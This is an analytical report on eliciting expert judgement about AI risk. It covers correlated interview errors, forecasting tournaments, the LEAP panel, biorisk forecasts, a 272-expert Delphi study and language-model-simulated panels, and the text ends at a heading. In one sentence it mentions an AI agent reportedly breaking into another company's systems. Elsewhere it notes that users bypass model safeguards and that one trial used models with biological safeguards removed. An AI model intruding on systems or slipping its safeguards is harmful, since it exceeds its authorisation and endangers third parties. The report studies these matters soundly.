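Their advantage should also be smaller on other subjects. A programmer at an AI lab can see how much code the models write, but has no special knowledge of Chinese intelligence operations. The same goes for the chance of a global catastrophe. In 2024, people working on the most advanced systems tended to give higher estimates of that chance, but nobody can yet say whether their estimates were more accurate.

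Many people at frontier labs shared at least the insiders' concerns about safety. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of these labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories to what appears to be the same letter. On 28 July it listed 1,134 people, of whom 867 gave their names. So about three-quarters of those listed were willing to state publicly a worry that Gladstone's sources had shared only in private. Future studies may be able to name more of the people who offer opinions, even if those who disclose security flaws still need protection.

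### Why 200 interviews may count for little more than 20

Gladstone's large number of interviews seems reassuring, but people who share friends, employers and reading are likely to share mistakes. Suppose each interviewee estimates the same quantity, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The effective sample size, meaning the number of fully independent people whose average would be equally precise, is:

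n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of interviewees. If we assume r is 0.2, a fifth of the variance in each person's error is common to everyone. Averaging over more interviewees reduces the individual part of the error towards zero but does not reduce the common part.

| Interviews | No shared error (r = 0) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
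| 200 | 200 | 18.3 | 4.9 |

If r is 0.2, increasing the number of interviews from 20 to 200 raises the effective number only from 4.2 to 4.9, and the effective number can never exceed 5 (1/r).

The 0.2 is only an illustration. Measuring r among Gladstone's interviewees would require their numerical answers to many questions with known outcomes. The formula also assumes that everyone's errors are equally large and equally correlated, but two colleagues at one lab probably share more mistakes than a lab researcher and a former spy.

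That unevenness affects whom a team should recruit. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views clustered. Suppose a team interviews ten people from each of two communities, with an error correlation of 0.2 within each community and none between them. The effective sample size is 7.1. Interviewing 200 people from one such community gives an effective sample size of only 4.9. Real communities overlap, so the gain would be smaller. If the two communities disagree sharply, readers need to see both positions, because the average may not match anyone's view.

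The formula applies to averaged estimates, but much of what Gladstone wanted was specific information that only a few people had. If one person in a hundred knows about a certain weakness in data centres, there is an 18 per cent chance that a random sample of 20 interviewees includes someone who does. With 200 interviewees, the chance is 87 per cent. Gladstone didn't choose its interviewees at random, and it improved its odds by taking former special forces operators to look at the building.

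## Expert forecasts about AI that have since been checked

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected thousands of dated forecasts about AI and has begun to compare them with events. Both experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. But when researchers tested how much AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory, it helped less than most forecasters had expected. An interview study of AI risk usually needs both kinds of judgement, because harm depends on what AI systems can do and on what people manage to do with them.

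### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were domain experts and superforecasters, forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

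| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

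If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50 per cent every time. But the four errors are closer to a single large one, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong.

The participants underestimated progress in some technologies and overestimated it in others. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also at least 30 times too high.

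Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. A research team can get this improvement with almost no extra work by recording a number from every interviewee and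 taking the median, instead of quoting the most striking interviewee.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the dangers by 2100. A forecaster's record on questions that resolve quickly is still useful for judging that forecaster, but here it didn't help readers choose between optimists and pessimists about extinction.

A weak relationship could still have gone undetected, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If the true correlation was 0.3 and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.25, the expected correlation in the data would be only 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have proved that the more accurate group was right about 2100.

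### The biological risk study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked more specifically how particular abilities of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters took part. The experts included heads of leading biology laboratories, think tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops tend to be well informed, but they probably also tend to consider the risk serious already.

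The median expert gave a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This rose to 1.5 per cent assuming an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

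The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if, in addition, AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Conditional estimates are more practical than a single overall figure, because readers can update them when the condition comes true. By the experts' own numbers, the news about o3 should have raised the estimated risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a later survey, several months after o3 had matched the virologists, the same institute asked 77 experts and superforecasters about the risk in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3 per cent.

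The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second group included more superforecasters and its question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. But if experts predict that a test score would mean a fivefold increase in danger, and then don't change their estimate much when they see that score, their prediction probably assumed more than the score itself. Some may have assumed that AI would also have become more capable in many other ways. An interviewer can find this out by asking what else the expert assumes.

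### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

That later survey accompanied an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless kind of virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of how many people in each group would complete all three tasks.

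| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because virologists underestimate how hard their routine tasks are for beginners. The size of their error is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

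The trial was also small. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the percentages mean that about five people succeeded without AI and four with it. A 95 per cent interval for the success rate with AI would run from about 1 to 13 per cent. This excludes the median forecast of 27 per cent, but not the possibility that AI gave beginners some real help.

Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

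Parry and colleagues also report that the forecasts moved closer together, and take this as a sign that the evidence helped build consensus. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some of the agreement may be due to anchoring. Before seeing either, they disagreed widely. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

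### The monthly panel

The institute's largest project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more systematic recruitment process than that of most interview studies. The researchers listed 4,013 highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. Members could also recommend others who met set criteria, and the panel eventually had 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

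Because many people on their original list didn't take part, Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the panel resembles that list in age, experience, gender, education and several other respects. These include affiliation with effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good, and some of whose members work on AI risk. The weighting made little difference to the results. Weighting can correct for having too few people of a certain kind, but not for any unmeasured difference between those who answer and those who don't.

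LEAP also pays for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for giving their real beliefs. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, about as long as a typical interview, but had background data and written rules for deciding each outcome.

No overall accuracy score for LEAP seems to have appeared by December 2026, but some of its forecasts can already be checked. Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

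A reader's comment there makes the miss look less dramatic. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. The previous leading models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, solving one more raises a model's score by about seven percentage points. Still, the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, and AI had solved five by around the start of that year.

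A model nearly reached a second forecast while the survey was still open. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. In April and May 2026 the record stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left.

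The panel's longer-term views have moved more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In nine months, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panellists may have updated too little, or they may reasonably think that test scores are weak evidence of how quickly firms and governments will adopt AI.

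### Two Millennium Prize problems

The panel's most obvious surprise came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve one of them or substantially assist in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

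AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with speeds that become infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a computer had checked the proof, which relied heavily on a strategy two Spanish mathematicians had developed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls that problem the "most classical and compelling" of the seven.

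If the proofs count under LEAP's rules, the event happened in 2026, within the period covered by the group's 60 per cent forecast for 2040. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is quite good (lower is better). The forecasts for 2030 and 2027 did worse, scoring 0.64 and 0.81.

A long-range forecast can also be sound even if the event happens early. An event with a constant 6 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 60 per cent chance of happening within 15 years, and it would happen in the first year about one time in 17. Well-calibrated forecasters will therefore sometimes be surprised, and people hear much more about these surprises than about the unlikely events that never happen.

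The event counts against the panel's timing. Suppose a reader was 80 per cent sure that the experts' 10 per cent forecasts about AI were well calibrated, and thought that if they were not, the events would happen half the time. After one such event happens, the reader should be only 44 per cent sure (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10)). The second proof came less than eleven weeks after the first, which makes luck a less convincing explanation, although the same improvement in AI probably led to both. The errors in the tournament and on the programming test also count against the calibration of expert forecasts about AI.

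The panellists also gave written reasons, some of which proved wrong. One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Another cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians could be 12 to 18 months away from solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier-Stokes. He was right about the problem and only slightly early, although a different company solved it first. Sceptics tended to dismiss such statements from companies.

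Other sceptics had a better reason, unrelated to AI's abilities. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so these sceptics considered 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that computer checking alone doesn't satisfy the institute, which also requires mathematicians to understand and broadly accept the proof. Some of the low forecasts were therefore about a committee's timetable, so averaging them with forecasts about AI produces a number that is hard to interpret.

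### Who answered the practitioner survey

LEAP's experts mostly study or build AI, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners who would have to respond if AI went wrong. The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Bridget Williams, a co-author of the survey who also worked on both biological risk studies, as saying that her institute had previously found this group very difficult to reach.

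The survey concerns threats to the United States and drew mostly on people who had worked for its government, so officials of other countries can have had little influence on the results. Ninety-three per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which leaves out most of the ordinary officials who would have to carry out any response. Laboratory scientists also seem to be scarce. Seventy per cent of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist who contributed to the project, said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people with laboratory experience or those who build AI models for biology.

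In their foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner say the sample size of more than 100 was chosen to avoid too much bias in either direction. But size alone can't correct for bias in who was selected. The survey's funder and partner, the Future of Life Institute, also ran a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that this changed any answers, but it is relevant to a headline result, that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable.

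The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It opened just after Anthropic had revealed Mythos and closed on 15 July 2026, days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

### How the wording changes the answer

The practitioners seem far more impressed by AI than LEAP's experts do. Sixty-three per cent of the practitioners expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). LEAP's median expert gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The two surveys overlapped by less than two weeks.

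Much of that gap may come from LEAP's question, which required a commercial system that could outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of LEAP's panel would also have to agree that such a system existed. Someone could expect an AGI-like system by 2032 and still think LEAP's conditions won't be met until much later.

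Wording can have an even larger effect within a single survey. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and about machines being able to take over every occupation. In the combined forecasts, the first had a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2047 and the second by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

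The form of the answer matters most for very small probabilities. In related research with members of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Others saw the odds of familiar rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", and they typically gave odds below one in a million. The examples may have acted as anchors, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But a person who thinks a risk is tiny can easily write "1 per cent" because it looks like a small number, and an interviewer who asks for the percentage chance of catastrophe invites the same mistake.

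Researchers can also misread their own questions. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) now gives the result as a predicted share of votes. The two can be very different, because a panellist who was certain that 23 per cent would choose the rapid scenario and 60 per cent another one would have answered 23 while believing that the rapid scenario had no chance of getting the most votes.

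A precisely worded question can still exclude an event that its writers cared about. In May and June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

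### From capability to harm

If experts underestimate how fast AI improves, they may also underestimate the harm it will do, and their own answers support this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

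| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who accepts these figures, ignores the possibilities between the two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance would put the overall risk by 2100 at 3.6 per cent. If recent events led the expert to raise that chance to 70 per cent, the risk would be 7.6 per cent. On this reasoning, people who underestimated how fast AI would progress should now be more worried than they were.

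But the estimate also depends on how much danger follows once AI has a given ability, and experts can err there in the opposite direction. An expert might give an AI system a 10 per cent chance of reaching some level of skill in virology, and think this would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. The expert's overall estimate is then 0.32 per cent (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.4). If AI does reach that level but adds only a tenth of the danger the expert expected, the two large errors cancel out and the true risk is also 0.32 per cent (0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2).

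Something similar may have happened in biology, where forecasters underestimated AI's score on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners. However, the evidence for the overestimate is one small trial with models from 2025, which did not test how much AI could help a trained virologist. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the others succeeded, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose to 0.7 per cent.

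AI's abilities probably lead to harm more directly in computer hacking than in biology. A beginner with good advice about viruses still has to keep cells alive for weeks, whereas an AI agent that finds a software flaw can often exploit it without human help. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI's abilities to arrive sooner than most experts say, and to expect some of the harm from hacking sooner too. The forecasts checked so far don't show whether experts' estimates of harm in biology are too high or too low.

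## A Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks, and panels simulated by language models

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s. It lets experts learn from one another's arguments without a meeting that the most senior or talkative person can dominate.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study that compared 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Its panel of 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. This result depends heavily on what counted as a catastrophe, and it doesn't give the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen.

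### Recruitment and the three rounds

The researchers recruited experts by emailing people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, putting a self-nomination form online, and approaching professional networks. To qualify, people needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk.

Saeri and colleagues could track responses only for the first two routes, where 826 invitations brought in 163 people. The other 40 per cent or so of the panel presumably came through the form and the networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than other experts. Only nine panellists said they worked at frontier AI companies, and 12 worked in government.

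The three rounds ran from September to November 2025:

1. Experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings.
2. They saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could revise their ratings.
3. They did the same again with the results of the second round.

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. For example, an expert might give 5 points to negligible harm, 15 to minor, 40 to substantial, 30 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. The experts did this once for "business as usual" and once for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

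Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. Drop-out distorts the result if the people who leave hold different views from those who stay. For example, if those who stayed gave a risk a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe on average, and those who left would have given it 10 per cent, the full panel's average would have been about 19 per cent.

### The main results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

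| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

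The order within this group means little, because the averages run only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point severity scale. The count of 18 is also less reliable than it looks, because a risk just above 10 per cent could easily have fallen just below it. Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold.

These figures are averages, which a worried minority can raise considerably. If eight experts say 5 per cent and two say 65 per cent, the average is 17 per cent, although most said 5. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. When there are few raters, even one person can shift the average noticeably. The average for environmental harm stayed at 12 per cent with mitigations, but it would have been about 9 if one of the 34 raters had given 10 per cent instead of 100.

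The panel agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. It judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in another area, such as global democratic collapse. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion values each life at $100,000. An expert who gave a risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a pandemic or of heavy losses from online fraud over a few years.

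The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, which left a gap in the scale, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

The change didn't fully solve the problem. In anonymous comments on cyberattacks, fraud and false information, one or more experts treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years, and argued that losses had already passed it. Anyone who read the scale this way would have given these risks a chance of catastrophe close to 100 per cent, and with 84 raters, each such answer adds more than a percentage point to the average.

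The panellist who asked about the gap in the scale also pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. A panellist commenting on a different risk asked whether to count all the harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. A good interviewer could have answered these questions on the spot, but the 272 people surveyed had to answer them separately.

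### Learning or conformity

When experts in a Delphi study move towards the group, they may have learned something or may just dislike disagreeing with it. Saeri and colleagues don't report how far answers moved between rounds, though they have published their data. The comments they selected show that some experts had reasons for changing their ratings. One raised their rating of education's vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly" after considering how many AI tools schools use and how much sensitive data they hold. Others kept their ratings, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

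The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but meant that experts who did nothing kept their old ratings. If ratings changed little, that could therefore reflect fatigue as much as conviction.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalysed a ransomware study in which nine human experts estimated the same quantities before and after a discussion. On the paper's measure, the spread of their answers fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. Yet the experts mentioned the panel's average or feedback in fewer than 1 per cent of their written explanations. People evidently move towards a group without writing that they do, so explanations alone can't rule out conformity.

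Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. The evidence would be better if experts who changed their answers could name the fact or argument that persuaded them, and if second answers were closer to the truth on questions whose answers the researchers knew.

### Adding up 18 risks

If 18 risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

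1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent

If they overlap completely, so that either all 18 cause a catastrophe or none does, the chance is only 10 per cent.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, because many of the risks share causes. In a hypothetical case, AI has a 20 per cent chance of advancing extremely fast. Each risk has a 40 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic if it does and a 2.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5), but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 49 per cent.

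| Relation between the 18 risks | Chance that at least one becomes catastrophic | Average number that do, if any does |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 10% | 18 |
| Shared cause, as above | 49% | 3.7 |
| Independence | 85% | 2.1 |

The study's figures only slightly narrow the range for the chance of at least one catastrophe. It must be at least 21.5 per cent, the chance of the most likely one. If all 24 risks were independent, it would be at least 93 per cent, based on the figures in the first table, 10 per cent for each of the other 13 risks and 5 per cent for each of the remaining six. If the risks tended to occur separately, the chance could be higher. These calculations treat the averages as one person's beliefs, although different experts rated different risks.

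The categories' definitions also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Competition between developers is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself. One disaster could therefore count under several of the 18 risks. The unpacking effect may have inflated the numbers too, since the experts judged so many risks one at a time.

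Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also state that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Anyone who reads only the team's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, could easily miss these warnings. One of its subheadings, "18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes", does not attribute the claim to expert judgement. The team then argues that a 10 per cent chance over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. That argument holds only if the probability is roughly right, and experts' record on AI so far gives limited reason to assume it is.

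Readers can reasonably conclude from the study that many people who work on AI risk think very large harm by 2030 is a serious possibility, and that they see several routes to it. The study doesn't support 85 per cent, or any other single figure, for the chance of catastrophe as a whole. It would have helped a lot to ask each expert for the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe of any kind by 2030. Comparing that answer with the expert's 24 separate estimates would also have shown whose numbers were inconsistent.

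### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure in which experts each make a private estimate, talk to one another, and then make a second private estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from hacking. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

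Murray and colleagues split a scenario into four numbers instead of asking directly for the chance of a disaster. These are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. For example, if 10 criminal groups make 200 attempts each, with a 5 per cent success rate and average damage of $165,000 per successful attempt, the expected damage is $16.5 million a year. Experts who disagree about the total can then see which of the four numbers they disagree about.

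The experts estimate each quantity at about five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest task on a standard test that the AI can solve. A question might be how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has an AI system that can solve a particular programming task but nothing harder. The experts then go through four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies background material, such as past incidents, and makes a private first estimate.
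2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons, while experienced forecasters question them.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combine the second estimates.

Each estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An expert might give limits of 10 and 50 per cent, a best guess of 25 per cent, and a confidence of 80 per cent. Considering both limits is meant to reduce overconfidence. The stated confidence matters when researchers compare ranges, because a narrow range given with 50 per cent confidence may reflect as much doubt as a wide one given with 90 per cent confidence.

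To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert, so it never mixes one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the defences. Strong disagreement, which a simple average would hide, also stays visible in the results.

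The researchers ran a small test of whether seeing an estimate would sway an expert. They sent a cybersecurity reviewer 12 probability estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one person, and a badly wrong number is easier to catch than one that is slightly off.

The protocol's results can still depend heavily on who takes part, because even careful discussion within a panel can't remove a difference between panels. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two panels of human experts estimated how likely malware development was to succeed with AI help. The panels' average answers differed by 16.6 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz.

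### What the protocol costs

Murray and colleagues say that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from each expert. If that means 40 hours each, which is only a guess, nine experts would spend 360 hours, compared with 14 hours for 14 one-hour interviews. At $300 an hour, the experts' time would cost $108,000 instead of $4,200. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time.

Most of the effort comes from the number of quantities, since a model can have dozens, each with five levels of AI ability. The four stages themselves are not slow, so a team with a few weeks could use them for the two or three numbers that matter most to its sponsor and rely on ordinary interviews for the rest.

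### Panels simulated by language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested replacing the experts with language models, which is much cheaper. They gave one model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. Each simulated expert made an estimate and explained it. Another instance of the model summarised the responses without naming anyone, and the five then revised their answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a rerun of the ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

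Their most impressive results are correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between estimates and true values, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The true values were AI systems' scores on three tests of hacking skill, not measures of risk. The researchers hid one score at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the others, in a single round with no feedback. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

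One of the high correlations also depends heavily on an easy distinction between two types of task. On a test called BountyBench, AI systems were far better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so anyone who knew this could get much of the pattern right. Within a single type of task, the correlation fell to 0.71.

Other checks suggest that the models were doing more than guessing. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so they did depend on relevant information. The models also did much worse when asked to recall one test's scores from memory, so it is unlikely that they had simply memorised the scores. Their uncertainty ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

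For actual risks, the researchers could compare the simulated panels only with human ones, which is a weak test because nobody knows whether the humans were right. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's answers were 5 points from those of one human panel, closer than the two human panels were to each other. On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels mostly agreed with the humans about probabilities but not always about quantities. When the panels estimated how many criminal groups would be active if they had the most capable AI, starting from 10 without AI, the human panel's median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175.

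### How a panel talked itself out of the right answer

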